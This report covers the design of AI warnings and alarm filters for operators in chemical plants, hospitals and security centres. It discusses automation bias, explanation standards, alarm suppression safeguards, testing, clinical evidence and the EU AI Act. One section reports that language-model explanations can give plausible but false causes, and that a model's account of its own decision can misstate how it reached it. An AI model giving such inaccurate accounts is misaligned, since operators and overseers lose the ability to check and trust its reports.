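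**Withholding doubtful advice** takes no reading time but can make operators less likely to act when they should. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested it with 259 clinicians who made treatment decisions about acute respiratory failure. Wrong AI predictions led them to treat more patients unnecessarily and to leave more patients who needed help untreated. When the system withheld those predictions, accuracy recovered, but clinicians were still more likely to undertreat patients. Only clinicians who had not used AI before undertreated more often, perhaps because they took the missing prediction as reassurance.

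The experiment withheld exactly the wrong predictions, which no real system can do. If a system withholds advice, it should show "No recommendation: assess the patient" instead of leaving the space blank.

### EASA's objectives for explanations

Adding a recommendation can make an aviation product subject to extra guidance. In Issue 02 of its concept paper, EASA sees no need for new explanation features in a system that only improves what people perceive, such as a better traffic detector (Level 1A). EASA expects explanations from Level 1B upwards, where the system helps people choose, for example by proposing a diversion airport. The table applies the eight objectives to the steam forecast.

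| Objective | What the applicant should do | Steam forecast |
|---|---|---|
| EXP-10 | Work out the need for explanation for each output relevant to a task | The forecast needs evidence; a notice that the server has stopped does not |
| EXP-11 | Present explanations clearly and unambiguously | "Boiler 1 output down 18%", not "utility anomaly" |
| EXP-12 | Make them relevant, so that the user can assess the decision or action | A fact that the operator can check on the boiler's own screen |
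| EXP-13 | Set the level of detail for the task, situation, user's expertise and trust | One line during the alarm, a full account for the engineer |
| EXP-14 | Let users adjust the detail where the system allows customisation | A trainee has the trends open by default |
| EXP-15 | Define when the explanation is available | Evidence with the warning, reasoning once shedding is complete |
| EXP-16 | Provide an explanation or more detail on request | One key opens the input trends |
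| EXP-17 | Ensure that the explanation is valid | Engineers test whether the listed inputs really raised the score |

According to EASA's notes on timing, a real-time explanation is neither necessary nor beneficial in a time-critical situation, which supports keeping alarm messages short. Training can provide part of the explanation beforehand, because an operator who knows how the system works can often infer why it has issued a warning.

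The note on trust is less convincing because it only describes what users want. According to the note, people who trust a system may accept less detail, while people who distrust it may ask for more. But an operator who trusts the system too much may be the one who most needs to see contrary evidence. The team should therefore set a minimum level of detail that nobody can switch off, such as the one checkable fact.

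The table uses the wording of Issue 02. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post about the opening chapters of the 2026 draft, EASA still distinguishes between end users, who get information suited to their task and the moment, and engineers and investigators, who get a deeper technical view. An EASA conference paper from September 2026 likewise says the level of explanation should fit the safety and operational context. As with EXP-18 and EXP-19, applicants should compare the wording with the latest issue.

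### Reasons written by a language model

Some suppliers may use a language model to turn another model's score into a readable paragraph. The paragraph may contain a false statement, such as that boiler 2 has tripped when boiler 1 has. It may also describe the plant's condition accurately but give a cause that had nothing to do with the alert. A language model that receives only the score and a few readings has no access to the forecasting model's calculation, so it can only produce a plausible explanation of it. Spitzer and colleagues cite evidence that even a model's explanation of its own decision can misstate how the model reached it and then be of little help in checking it.

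Readers may not notice that an explanation is wrong when the recommendation is right. When GPT-4's diagnosis was correct, radiologists who saw its step-by-step reasoning followed the diagnosis in 91% of cases with a correct explanation and 94% of cases with a wrong one. Following the diagnosis was the right choice either way, but the mistakes in the reasoning evidently did not deter them. In a plant, a correct forecast that gives the wrong cause could lead the operator to shed the right equipment but then send a technician to the wrong boiler.

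*Augmentation or erosion?* considers it plausible that fluent, confident text makes automation bias more likely, but found no study that tested this directly. But the radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were right 12 percentage points more often than those without AI and seven points more often than those who saw only a diagnosis. Part of that advantage may come from better advice, because GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases with reasoning and 75% without. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where the output was equally right or wrong in every format, the reasoning had no significant effect. The radiologists also had no time limit, and the reasoning averaged 189 words, or 47 seconds of reading.

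Language-model text is better suited to a review after the event than to the first screen of an alarm. The first screen should use fixed wording, with numbers taken directly from the plant's data, so that the same condition always looks the same. If the team puts generated text behind a click, each factual statement should link to the reading that supports it. The text should call an input a cause only if engineers have shown that it affects the score, for example by changing one input at a time and recalculating. If the language model is slow or unavailable, the alarm should appear without the generated text.

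### One warning, written badly and well

Here is the steam forecast as a language model might write it:

> The AI assistant has identified an unusual pattern in utility behaviour that may indicate a higher risk of a steam-related event. The most likely cause is increased heating demand from the cold weather. Operators could review non-essential loads, check boiler performance or keep monitoring. The assistant is 72% confident in this assessment. Please respond as soon as is convenient.

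This warning takes about 17 seconds to read and doesn't identify the header, the time of the dip or the deadline for acting. It offers three actions without choosing one, and "continuing to monitor the situation" is not a response. The 72% could refer to the pattern, the event or the cause. The forecasting model in this example has no weather data, so the weather cannot have triggered the alert. The weather explanation sounds sensible, though, and an operator who believed it might not look at boiler 1.

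The rewritten message takes about seven seconds to read:

> **STEAM HEADER 2 LOW: PREDICTED 14:14**
> Shed group C by 14:10
> Boiler 1 output down 18% since 13:50; header pressure still normal
> 7 of 10 such forecasts come true

The operator learns from the third line where to check and that the header's gauge will not yet show the problem. If the boiler's display shows full output, the operator has a specific reason to doubt the forecast and can reject it with one key. A click opens the trends for the boiler and the header, the inputs that raised the score most, and the reason for choosing group C. If the dip were due at 14:06, leaving two minutes to begin shedding, the first screen would need only the top two lines, with the new times, and the evidence could appear only after a click.

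## Letting an AI system filter, group or reorder existing alarms

The AI warnings described so far add information to the operator's screen. An AI system can also mark, move or hide alarms that other equipment raises. Mistakes are more serious here because hiding an alarm removes a protection that used to work, whereas a poor forecast leaves the plant's existing alarms in place.

The main reason to take that risk is that operators cannot keep up with an alarm flood.

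### One fault and 40 alarms

Suppose cooling water pump A at the invented plant trips at 14:00 and the standby pump fails to start. Forty alarms follow within ten minutes, from low water flow to high temperatures in the reactor and the distillation column. The loss of cooling water causes 39 of them. The other sounds at 14:06, when a leaking oil line lowers a compressor's oil pressure. Restoring the water will not stop the leak, and the compressor will be damaged at 14:11 unless the operator shuts it down first.

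The table lists five things an AI system could do, from least to most risky, and for each, what happens if the system mistakes the oil alarm for another effect of the lost water.

| Operation | What the operator sees | Result for the oil alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighting | All 40 alarms in their usual order, with the pump trip outlined | In its usual place, unmarked |
| Grouping by probable cause | All 40 under the heading "Probable cause: cooling water lost" | Visible, but under the wrong heading |
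| Reordering | The pump trip first, its supposed effects last | On the second page of the list |
| Delaying | The pump trip now, the others after ten minutes if still active | Appears at 14:16, five minutes too late |
| Hiding | Only the pump trip | Never appears |

Highlighting changes the least, although operators may stop reading the alarms without an outline.

Grouping helps because the operator has to fix the fault, not answer 40 alarms one by one. *LMT* (2026) describes a way to learn such groups from alarm records. In its simulated example, a problem with a plant's feed sets off alarms in the reactor, the catalyst, the column and finally the safety system. But the learned links only show which alarms tend to come before others, so an unrelated oil alarm six minutes into a cooling failure could easily fit the pattern by coincidence.

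The heading may also name the wrong cause. In *Every Alarm Has a Cause*, Mandarapu and Kunkunuru (2026) simulated alarm storms in telecom networks, so they knew the true cause of every alarm. A one-line rule that picks the device with the earliest critical alarm as the cause was right 65% of the time. A language model was right 60% of the time, or 62.5% when it could query a map of the network. On real operators' alarms, the rule was right 77% of the time. A plant should therefore try the rule before buying a model, and the heading should include the word "probable". Grouping also hides the individual alarms if the group collapses to show only its heading.

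The success of that rule also shows that the order in which alarms arrive is evidence about the cause. Reordering can remove that evidence, so a reordered list needs to show the time of each alarm and let the operator return to the original order with one key.

Delaying notifications is appropriate for alarms that can safely wait. *Cryogenics and purification systems of the ICARUS T600 detector installation at Fermilab* (2025) describes a system that notifies on-call staff of critical alarms at any hour, but delays messages about non-critical alarms raised at night until business hours. This rule depends on the type of alarm, not on a model's guess about its cause.

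Hiding an alarm can remove the operator's only chance to act. *OperAItor* (2026) describes a simulated chemical process in which engineers set alarm limits so that an abnormal condition first raises an alarm, then triggers an interlock (an automatic protective action) and finally stops the plant. If the AI system hides the alarm, the operator may learn of the problem only when the interlock acts.

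The FAA's circular on flight crew alerts allows designers to inhibit alerts, or prevent them from appearing, when an alert could itself cause a hazard, when the information is unnecessary, or when a single higher-level alert can replace a set of consequential alerts. The last case fits 39 of the 40 alarms. But the circular also asks for analyses and tests showing that delayed or inhibited alerts do not harm safety. Engineers can test a fixed rule, such as "hide low-flow alarms on the coolers while both pumps are stopped", in every state it covers, but they cannot do this for a model that makes a new judgment for each flood of alarms. A fixed rule is therefore the better choice for any combination of alarms they can foresee.

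### The Torino control-room experiment

Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces*, describe an experiment at the Politecnico di Torino with a simulated formaldehyde plant that had 80 alarms. The 92 volunteers, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, formed four groups of 23:

| Group | Alarm list | Procedures | AI support |
|---|---|---|---|
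| 1 | All alarms white | On paper | None |
| 2 | Red, orange and yellow by priority | On paper | None |
| 3 | Same as group 2 | On screen | None |
| 4 | Same as group 2 | On screen | Recommended actions |

After up to 45 minutes of training, each person handled three faults lasting 15 to 18 minutes. The third was a cooling failure that threatened to overheat the reactor and caused an alarm flood. The researchers recorded people's actions, eye movements, pulse and skin response. They also asked questions to measure workload and situation awareness (how well people understood what was happening and what would happen next).

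*Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) analysed the logs of 87 participants. During the flood, people with coloured priorities let the reactor reach its highest temperature alarm less often than people with white alarms (p = 0.034), and they kept it under control for longer. In the two calmer scenarios, the groups differed little. Seven of the 31 comparisons between these groups were significant, where one or two would be expected by chance, so the colours probably had some effect, but the evidence that they reduced errors is modest. One of the seven favoured the white alarms, because that group's settings were closer to the written procedure.

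Both groups had about the same number of alarms during the flood, so the experiment supports highlighting alarms but doesn't show whether hiding some would have helped. The colours showed each alarm's assigned priority and were not chosen by an AI system.

The AI support in group 4 recommended actions but did not change the alarm list. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) compared 47 people with and without it. Those with AI support responded faster, followed the procedure more accurately and reported a lower workload, but the plant ended up in about the same condition. The paper's abstract reports better situation awareness, but its results section reports worse. *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues) also found worse situation awareness and suggests that operators may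 rely too much on the system's guidance. The comparison averaged all three scenarios, so it can't show whether the AI support helped during the flood.

The observers' notes in *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety* (2024), by Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, may be more useful to a designer. During the alarm flood, a supervisor told participants to concentrate only on the reactor alarm, but none of them did. Telling people which alarm matters may not be enough while the others keep distracting them, and this is the study's best argument for removing some alarms.

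The notes also describe people who tried to follow the AI system and the on-screen procedure together, thought the two conflicted, and gave up on the AI system. Operators may distrust an AI filter in the same way. *Designing for Uncertainty in AI* (Ljungberg and Kjellberg, 2026), a thesis on paper mills, cites research in which operators' trust in automation often fell during disturbances, which is when alarm floods occur.

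### True alerts closed by mistake

Most of the recent measurements of AI filtering come from security operations centres. Analysts there triage alerts by closing those they judge harmless, which may never be reviewed again, and escalating the rest for investigation.

People also make mistakes when separating real incidents from false alerts. *SIR-Bench* (2026) estimates from operational data that experienced analysts recognise 85–90% of real incidents, missing the other 10–15%, and reject 70–80% of false alerts.

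*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) tested a language model that reviewed alerts before analysts saw them. The model closed about 90% of the false alerts, but also 21 to 31 of the 59 alerts for which its input included part of an attack. Some attacks had raised several alerts and remained visible through another one, but 12 to 17 of the 39 attacks that the detectors had caught disappeared from the queue completely.

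In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) replayed 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from attacks, to five common designs of AI agent. The agents could search the surrounding records before deciding. The best design wrongly closed 40% of the attack alerts and the worst closed 70%. The agents often treated an empty search as evidence that nothing was wrong, although it showed only that one search had found nothing. Asking an agent to review its own decision led to more errors. In one design, the review corrected 16 wrong decisions but changed 79 right ones to wrong.

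Tsegai and colleagues then built AIDA, in which one agent proposes a decision, a second challenges it and a third decides between them. The system requires stronger evidence to close an alert than to escalate it.

| Triage by | True alerts wrongly closed | False alerts correctly closed |
|---|---|---|
| Human analysts (*SIR-Bench*) | 10–15% | 70–80% |
| Language model (*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*) | 36–53% | About 90% |
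| Five agent designs (Tsegai and colleagues) | 40–70% | At least 89% |
| AIDA (Tsegai and colleagues) | 3% | About 99% |

The rows are only roughly comparable because they come from different alerts. AIDA's result also looks better than it is, because two web-server rules produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. A fixed instruction to escalate every alert from those two rules and close the rest would have wrongly closed five attack alerts, compared with AIDA's seven. AIDA may do equally well on a harder mix of alerts, but this test didn't measure that.

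A small test can make an AI system look better or worse than it is. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), GPT-5 correctly closed all 30 false alerts in one collection and recognised four of the five attacks. With only five attacks, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate runs from 28% to 99%.

A purchaser should also ask how a supplier decided which alerts were true. *CORTEX* (2025) describes an earlier system, AACT, that learns to close alerts by imitating analysts' past actions. If a supplier scores such a system against those same actions, the system is marked correct for closing an alert about a real attack whenever the analysts wrongly closed it too.

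### How many true alarms a filter hides

A team can estimate the damage before it installs a filter:

hidden true alarms = all alarms × share that are true × share of true alarms wrongly hidden

Suppose a site gets 10,000 alarms a month and 2% of them, or 200, are true. A filter hides 90% of the false ones, which is 8,820 alarms. The number of true alarms it hides depends on its error rate:

| True alarms wrongly hidden | Number per month | Share of all hidden alarms that are true |
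|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 | 0.02% |
| 3% | 6 | 0.07% |
| 10% | 20 | 0.23% |
| 40% | 80 | 0.90% |

A supplier could make a bad filter sound safe by quoting the last column. Even the worst filter in the table is right about more than 99% of the alarms it hides, but it still hides 80 real dangers a month.

### Whether to hide alarms at all

The argument for hiding some alarms is that people cannot read them all. If the staff at this site have time to check 1,200 alarms a month and choose them at random, they will find 24 of the 200 true ones. With a filter that wrongly hides 3% of the true alarms, they can check all 1,174 that remain and find 194. Even the filter that hides 40% of the true alarms would let them find 120. Requiring people to review every alert would still leave some true ones missed. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) models analysts who recognise 90% of true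 alerts. When they review all alerts instead of a few, false alarms reaching the next stage fall from 12.6% to 0.7%, but detection also falls, from 97.1% to 88.5%.

The argument against filtering is that a miss is harder to correct when the system has hidden the alarm. An operator who overlooks an alarm in a long list may notice it a minute later, or a colleague may. If the alarm is not on the list, both have reason to think that all is well.

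Hiding the consequences of a fault can also weaken the operator's understanding of it. The 39 cooling alarms are repetitive, but they show how far and how fast the fault has spread. Ruskin and Clebone Ruskin similarly note that controllers and railway staff learn useful things by overhearing conversations meant for others. The fall in situation awareness at Torino is also a reason for concern, though it came from recommended actions rather than missing alarms.

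Much of this disagreement disappears if the AI system moves doubtful alarms to the end of the queue instead of closing them. The staff who check 1,200 alarms would still find the same 194 true ones, and on a quiet day they could work further down the list. The equivalent in a control room is to silence the alarms that the AI system judges to be consequences of another alarm, but leave them in the list. Reordering gives most of the benefit of hiding, so a team should try it first. However, staff may never reach the end of the queue. A site where they fail to reach it month after month is hiding alarms in practice, and needs the same safeguards as a site that hides them deliberately.

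### Safeguards for hidden alarms

Operators need a way to see everything the system has hidden. Under the FAA circular, a crew that has acknowledged and cleared a message should similarly be able to recall it if the condition persists. For an AI filter, one key could open a list of the hidden alarms with the time and reason for each. An operator who wonders why the compressor sounds wrong could then find the oil alarm.

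The screen also has to show when suppression is active, because an empty alarm list could otherwise mean either that there are no alarms or that the system has hidden them. When a crew inhibits an alert by hand, the circular calls for a "clear and unmistakable" indication for as long as the inhibit lasts. This indication is even more important with an AI filter, because the operator did not choose what to hide. It could read "39 alarms hidden: cooling water lost".

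Using interviews and incident reports, Ruskin and Clebone Ruskin found that controllers can miss hazards after silencing or suspending alarms. On one US radar display, a conflict stays visible after the controller suppresses its sound and flashing. Ruskin and Clebone Ruskin also want the status of suppressed signals to be easy to check when one controller takes over from another. For example, a relief operator who arrives at 14:08 will not have seen the filter start.

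An AI system should never be able to filter, group or reorder certain alarms, whatever its confidence. These include fire, toxic gas and any other alarm where a missed response could kill someone, as well as alarms for faults in the AI system itself. An alarm like the one for oil pressure also belongs on the list, because the operator has only five minutes to respond and no later alarm would come in time. Engineers can enforce the list outside the model and test it by triggering each alarm in turn. The list has to stay short, however, because a plant that protects half its alarms will still have alarm floods.

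If the filter fails, the hidden alarms should return in order of priority, with one sound for each priority level, because a separate sound for each of, say, forty alarms would cause another alarm flood.

Finally, somebody has to check what the filter hid. One precedent to follow is the formal review of 20% of suppressed aircraft pairs in areas where the FAA has switched off conflict alerts. If the review finds even one wrongly suppressed alert, that is enough for the alerts to be switched back on.

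Reviewing the same fraction of hidden alarms, a random 20%, would not always expose a bad filter at the invented site. If the filter hides 20 true alarms a month, the sample has a 99% chance of including at least one. The chance falls to 74% if it hides six and 36% if it hides two. The sample would also contain about 1,765 alarms, which would take 147 hours to review at five minutes each. It would take less time to review every hidden alarm of the more serious types and a smaller random sample of the rest. The random sample is essential because reviewing only the cases where the model had low confidence would never reveal the ones it got wrong with high confidence.

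Reviewers who know that the AI system hid an alarm may be inclined to agree with it. To counter this, the site can mix in alarms that the filter left visible, without telling reviewers which are which. The site should also decide in advance what it will do if reviewers find a wrongly hidden alarm. If it followed the air traffic rule, one wrongly hidden oil alarm would be enough to stop the filter from hiding oil alarms until engineers had corrected the fault and tested the filter on recorded alarm floods.

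## Testing the design and watching it in service

An AI warning needs several kinds of test, and a team should begin with those in which a mistake harms nobody. Replaying recorded alarm floods can show whether a filter would have hidden the oil alarm, but not whether an operator would have noticed that something was missing.

| Step | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Walkthrough with operators | Whether they understand the warning and know what to do | Whether the model is right, or how people act under pressure |
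| Shadow mode | PPV, misses, number of alerts and warning time on live data | Whether anyone would respond well |
| Simulator trial | Responses to rare dangers, simultaneous alerts and AI errors | Habits that form over months of uneventful shifts |
| Limited release | Effects on real work and, with a comparison group, on outcomes | Very rare failures, or results at other sites |
| Full use | Rare failures, drift and changing habits | What would have happened without the system |

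### Walking through the design with operators

The air traffic handbook by Ruskin and Clebone Ruskin gives a structure for the first step. It describes an alert by 15 properties in five categories. For each category, the last column adds a question about the steam forecast.

| Category | Properties | Question for the operator |
|---|---|---|
| How | Modality, priority, saliency (how noticeable it is), disruptiveness | Would this pull you away from a more urgent alarm? |
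| What | Distinguishability, exclusivity (having only one meaning), familiarity, consistency, informativeness | Can you tell it from the ordinary low-pressure alarm? |
| Where | Location, recipient | Would you notice it while walking around the plant? |
| When | Temporality (when it starts and stops), suppressibility | Does it leave you time to shed group C? |
| Why | Perceived accuracy, perceived reliability | How many false forecasts would you put up with? |

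For a new alert, at least three controllers rate the importance of each property from 0 to 5, so the designers can measure how much the raters agree. A human factors specialist then interviews controllers about at least the three most important properties. The designers build a prototype, the controllers score it from 0 (poorly designed) to 5 (perfectly designed), and the cycle repeats until the result is satisfactory. Anyone who has to change the alert years later can find the reasons for each choice in the written record.

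Ruskin and Clebone Ruskin first tried the framework on the existing conflict alert, and the controllers agreed that it left out nothing important. They then used it to design an alarm for microbursts, which are sudden, strong downdraughts. At a national meeting, 62 controllers who had not seen the prototype evaluated it, and their preferences matched those of the small team that had helped design it. This is reasonable evidence that a small group of experienced operators can represent a larger one.

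However, these studies collected opinions and did not measure whether controllers responded faster or missed fewer dangers. The framework also covers errors only as operators perceive them, and nobody can judge from a prototype how often a model will be wrong. A walkthrough of an AI warning therefore needs extra questions, such as what operators think "7 of 10 such forecasts come true" means and what they would do if the screen showed "Forecast outside tested conditions".

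### Shadow mode and the number of cases to judge

In shadow mode, the team should log the time at which each alert would have reached the screen. If a laboratory enters a blood result two hours late, a model that uses the result could not have warned anyone when the nurse drew the blood.

The team must also decide beforehand what to do if a hidden alert points to a danger to a patient that nobody has noticed. A reviewer who reads the alerts the same day and calls the ward protects that patient but changes the outcome, so the team should mark such cases in the records.

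To measure the PPV, reviewers judge a sample of alerts as true or false, preferably without seeing the model's score. The number of alerts they need is:

n = 1.96² × PPV × (1 − PPV) ÷ margin²

The invented hospital ward expects a PPV of 38% at its higher threshold. To estimate it to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence, the reviewers need 91 alerts (3.84 × 0.38 × 0.62 ÷ 0.10² = 90.5, rounded up). The ward gets about 16 a day, so six days would be enough. Estimating it to within five points would take about 360 alerts.

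The formula assumes that the alerts are independent. Five alerts for one patient provide little more information than one, so the reviewers should count only the first alert for each patient or collect a larger sample. They should also spread the sample over several weeks, because one week in July may not represent the winter.

Reviewers cannot find misses by judging alerts, because a miss produces no alert. They have to search among the cases without alerts. The ward's system raises no alert for about 484 patients a day, four of whom deteriorate.

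A random sample of 91 silent cases would contain no misses almost half the time. Even if reviewers examined 300 silent cases and found no misses, the true miss rate could be as high as 1% (roughly three divided by the number of cases), or nearly five misses a day.

Starting from bad outcomes is quicker. The team lists every cardiac arrest, unexpected death and unplanned transfer to intensive care, then checks whether an alert came early enough to help. With about 93 such cases, it could estimate a sensitivity near 60% to within 10 points. This search overlooks patients whom a nurse rescued without an alert, so the team still needs to sample some patients who had no alert. It can sample more heavily from just below the alert threshold, where misses are most likely, as long as it corrects for the uneven sampling when calculating the total.

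### What to measure

| Measure | Calculation | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| PPV | True alerts ÷ judged alerts | Counting an alert as false because treatment worked |
| Misses | Dangerous conditions with no timely alert ÷ all dangerous conditions | Looking only at cases with alerts |
| Alert load | Alerts per person per shift, and in the worst ten minutes | Averaging over all staff when one nurse gets most of the alerts |
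| Response time | Time from the alert to the first useful action | Stopping the clock when someone acknowledges the alert |
| Response to true alerts | True alerts acted on ÷ all true alerts | Ignoring action that staff took before the alert |
| Response to false alerts | False alerts acted on ÷ all false alerts | Treating a quick check and an unnecessary treatment as equally bad |
| Outcome | Deaths, injuries, shutdowns or lost production | Crediting the alert with every improvement |

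The override rate is easier to collect than any of these, since most software records when someone dismisses an alert. Suppose two wards each get 100 alerts, 40 of them true, and nurses on both wards override 60. On the first ward, they act on 38 true alerts and two false ones. On the second, they act on 16 true alerts and 24 false ones, which is what they would average by choosing at random. The override rate is 60% on both wards, but two deteriorating patients go without a response on the first and 24 on the second.

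A falling override rate can also be a bad sign. If managers reprimand nurses for overriding alerts, some nurses will press "accept" without examining the patient.

### A simulator trial with planted errors

The FAA circular on flight crew alerts lists eight things an evaluation should cover. The right-hand column shows how the invented plant might test each for its steam forecast.

| FAA item | Test for the steam forecast |
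|---|---|
| Visual, aural and tactile aspects | Play the sound over normal control-room noise |
| Effectiveness, workload, errors and confusion | See whether operators shed group C in time, and nothing else |
| Inhibition and suppression, and access to the controls | Silence the forecast and check that it returns as the deadline approaches |
| Integration with other systems, including labels | Check that the message leads to the right procedure |
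| Operation during failures | Stop the server while a forecast is on the screen |
| Compatibility with other displays, including multiple warnings | Start a gas alarm during the spoken forecast |
| No nuisance alerts or interference | Run several hours of normal operation |
| Inhibits for particular phases and configurations | Simulate a start-up, when steam pressure varies anyway |

The circular calls for testing alerts individually and in combination, with pilots of varied backgrounds and expertise. It also calls for a mix of analysis, laboratory tests, simulation and flight tests. A manufacturer's evaluation can contribute to approval but is not enough by itself.

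The list includes failed equipment but not a confident prediction that is wrong. To test an AI warning, the team has to introduce such errors deliberately. The plant's trial could include a false forecast, a missed dip, a correct forecast with the wrong cause, an instruction to shed the wrong group, and a score that stopped updating 20 minutes earlier.

An operator who sees an error in the first five minutes may distrust everything after it. In the mammogram study, ten correct suggestions came before the first wrong one, and a simulator trial should also give trust time to build. Errors should be about as rare as in service, which makes them hard to study. If 20 operators each receive one wrong instruction and none of them follows it, as many as 14% of all operators might still follow such an instruction.

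Some sessions need to run without the AI system, because only a comparison can show whether its errors do more harm than its correct warnings prevent. People in a simulator expect trouble, so they will probably respond faster than operators on a quiet night shift.

### What hospital studies have found

A large recent study comes from RWJBarnabas Health, a New Jersey hospital group that uses the Epic Deterioration Index, a machine-learning score for patients on ordinary wards. The trade publication Becker's Hospital Review reports that a committee began validating the index at the group's main hospital in February 2023. The committee checked how often alerts fired and whether they concerned the right patients, found the system too sensitive, and adjusted it. It also chose to send alerts to the hospital's rapid response team (critical-care staff who go to patients on the wards) instead of to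 the bedside nurse or attending doctor.

Nahass and colleagues (2026) studied 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 hospitals and published the results in *NEJM AI*. According to Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients*, the death rate among these patients fell from 23.1% to 18.6% after the hospitals introduced the system, and the odds of death, adjusted for risk, fell by 18%. Rapid response teams went to patients in 37.5% of stays, up from 25.3%, but transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly.

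A comparison of patients before and after a change cannot prove that the notifications caused the reduction, although Pennic (2026) writes in *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams* that the study proved this. The unadjusted odds of death fell by 24%, so measured differences between the two groups account for part of the improvement, and unmeasured differences may account for more. For example, if nurses recorded vital signs more often after the launch, more patients might briefly have crossed the high-risk score of 60, and the high-risk group would then have included people who were less ill.

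The size of the effect also suggests that several changes contributed to it. An 18% fall in the odds would take a death rate of 23.1% to about 19.8%, or 3.3 fewer deaths per 100 patients. The response teams made about 12 extra visits per 100 stays. If those visits were the only cause, more than one in four would have had to prevent a death. RWJBarnabas Health (2026) credits a combination of staff education, greater clinical awareness, alerts in the health record and automatic notifications. A senior author of the study attributed the benefit to "the partnership around the algorithm" rather than to the algorithm itself.

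Automatic notification has had similar results without a predictive model. In another before-and-after study, *Effect of an automated notification system for deteriorating ward patients* (Subbe, Duller and Bellomo, 2017), a British hospital began sending abnormal vital signs directly to its response team. Notifications rose from 405 to 524, and deaths fell from 173 among 2,139 patients (8.1%) to 147 among 2,263 (6.5%).

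Two studies made better comparisons but still did not randomise patients. Mount Sinai's *AI Can Help Doctors Make Better Decisions and Save Lives* describes a trial with 2,740 patients on four units in New York. The system created alerts for two groups of patients but sent staff the alerts for only one group. Patients whose staff received the alerts were 43% more likely to have their care escalated and significantly less likely to die. The units may have differed in other ways, but withholding the alerts allowed researchers to compare patients whom the same model had flagged.

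*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* compared patients just above and just below the alert threshold. These patients are much alike, but only those above the threshold trigger an alert, so a sudden difference in outcomes at that point probably comes from the alert and the response to it. In four units of an academic hospital, the Epic index and a joint procedure for nurses and doctors reduced escalations, which included response-team calls, intensive-care transfers and cardiac arrests, by 10.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 20.1). The result applies only to patients near the threshold.

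The Mount Sinai study treated more escalation as a sign that staff were acting early, while this one treated less escalation as success. A hospital should decide before a trial which escalations it wants to increase. Response-team calls measure what staff did, not patient outcomes such as deaths and cardiac arrests.

Randomised trials have produced mixed results. In a trial of 571 patients in St Louis, Kollef and colleagues (2014) tested automatic deterioration alerts sent to a response team. Transfers to intensive care were almost equal with and without the alerts (17.8% and 18.2%), as were deaths (7.3% and 7.7%), although patients in the alert group went home about a day earlier. The trial was too small to rule out a worthwhile effect on deaths. An earlier trial at the same hospital, in which the alerts went to ward nurses, also found no reduction in transfers or deaths.

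The strongest positive evidence comes from a trial of CONCERN, a model that uses patterns in nurses' record-keeping, such as extra checks at night, as signs that the nurses are worried about a patient. The trial randomised whole hospital units. Staff in the intervention units saw the model's warnings, while in the other units it ran without showing them. A copy of the trial's registration on Syfrah lists deaths in hospital and length of stay as the primary outcomes, so the researchers could not choose whichever measure looked best afterwards. Rossetti and colleagues (2025) reported that, across about 60,900 hospital stays, the risk of death was 36% lower and stays were 11% shorter in the intervention units, but unplanned transfers to intensive care were 25% higher.

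AI warnings can therefore save lives, but a hospital cannot assume that a different model, or the same model with fewer staff to respond, will do so.

### Separating the alert from the response

In most of these studies, the hospital gave staff new information and also gave patients more attention. If patients benefit mainly because critical-care staff visit more often, regular rounds might help as much as an AI system. A trial with four groups can separate the two effects. The table gives invented numbers of deaths per 1,000 high-risk patients:

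| | No AI alerts | AI alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Usual staff | 230 | 225 |
| Extra response-team visits | 205 | 185 |

Extra visits alone prevent 25 deaths, alerts alone prevent five, and the two together prevent 45. Adding alerts to the extra visits prevents 20 more deaths because the alerts direct the team's visits to the right patients. A before-and-after study of the whole package would credit all 45 prevented deaths to "the AI system".

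A cheaper trial could give two groups the same number of extra visits. The model would select which patients to visit in one group, and an existing score or the nurses would select them in the other. The simpler method might do well. When Edelson, Churpek and colleagues (2024) compared six early warning scores at seven Connecticut and Rhode Island hospitals, the Epic index ranked patients slightly less well than NEWS, a public score that adds up points for abnormal vital signs (AUROC 0.81 versus 0.83).

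### The rules in December 2026

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires suppliers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or override it, and stop the system. A simulator trial with planted errors tests most of these abilities directly.

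The article does not apply yet. High-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III were due to comply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI (Regulation (EU) 2026/1744), entered into force on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date for Annex III systems as 2 December 2027. For AI that is part of a regulated product or serves as its safety component, the date is 2 August 2028, according to the law firm VdA.

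Annex III includes safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, and systems that triage emergency patients. A warning system in a power station could therefore fall under the 2027 date, while a sepsis model regulated as a medical device would normally fall under the 2028 date. The invented chemical plant's steam forecast may not count as high-risk. Under the Act's recitals, components used only for cybersecurity are not safety components, so most alerts in security centres are probably excluded.

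The Act also requires organisations that use high-risk systems to monitor them in operation. If an organisation has reason to think a system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend its use and inform the supplier and the authorities.

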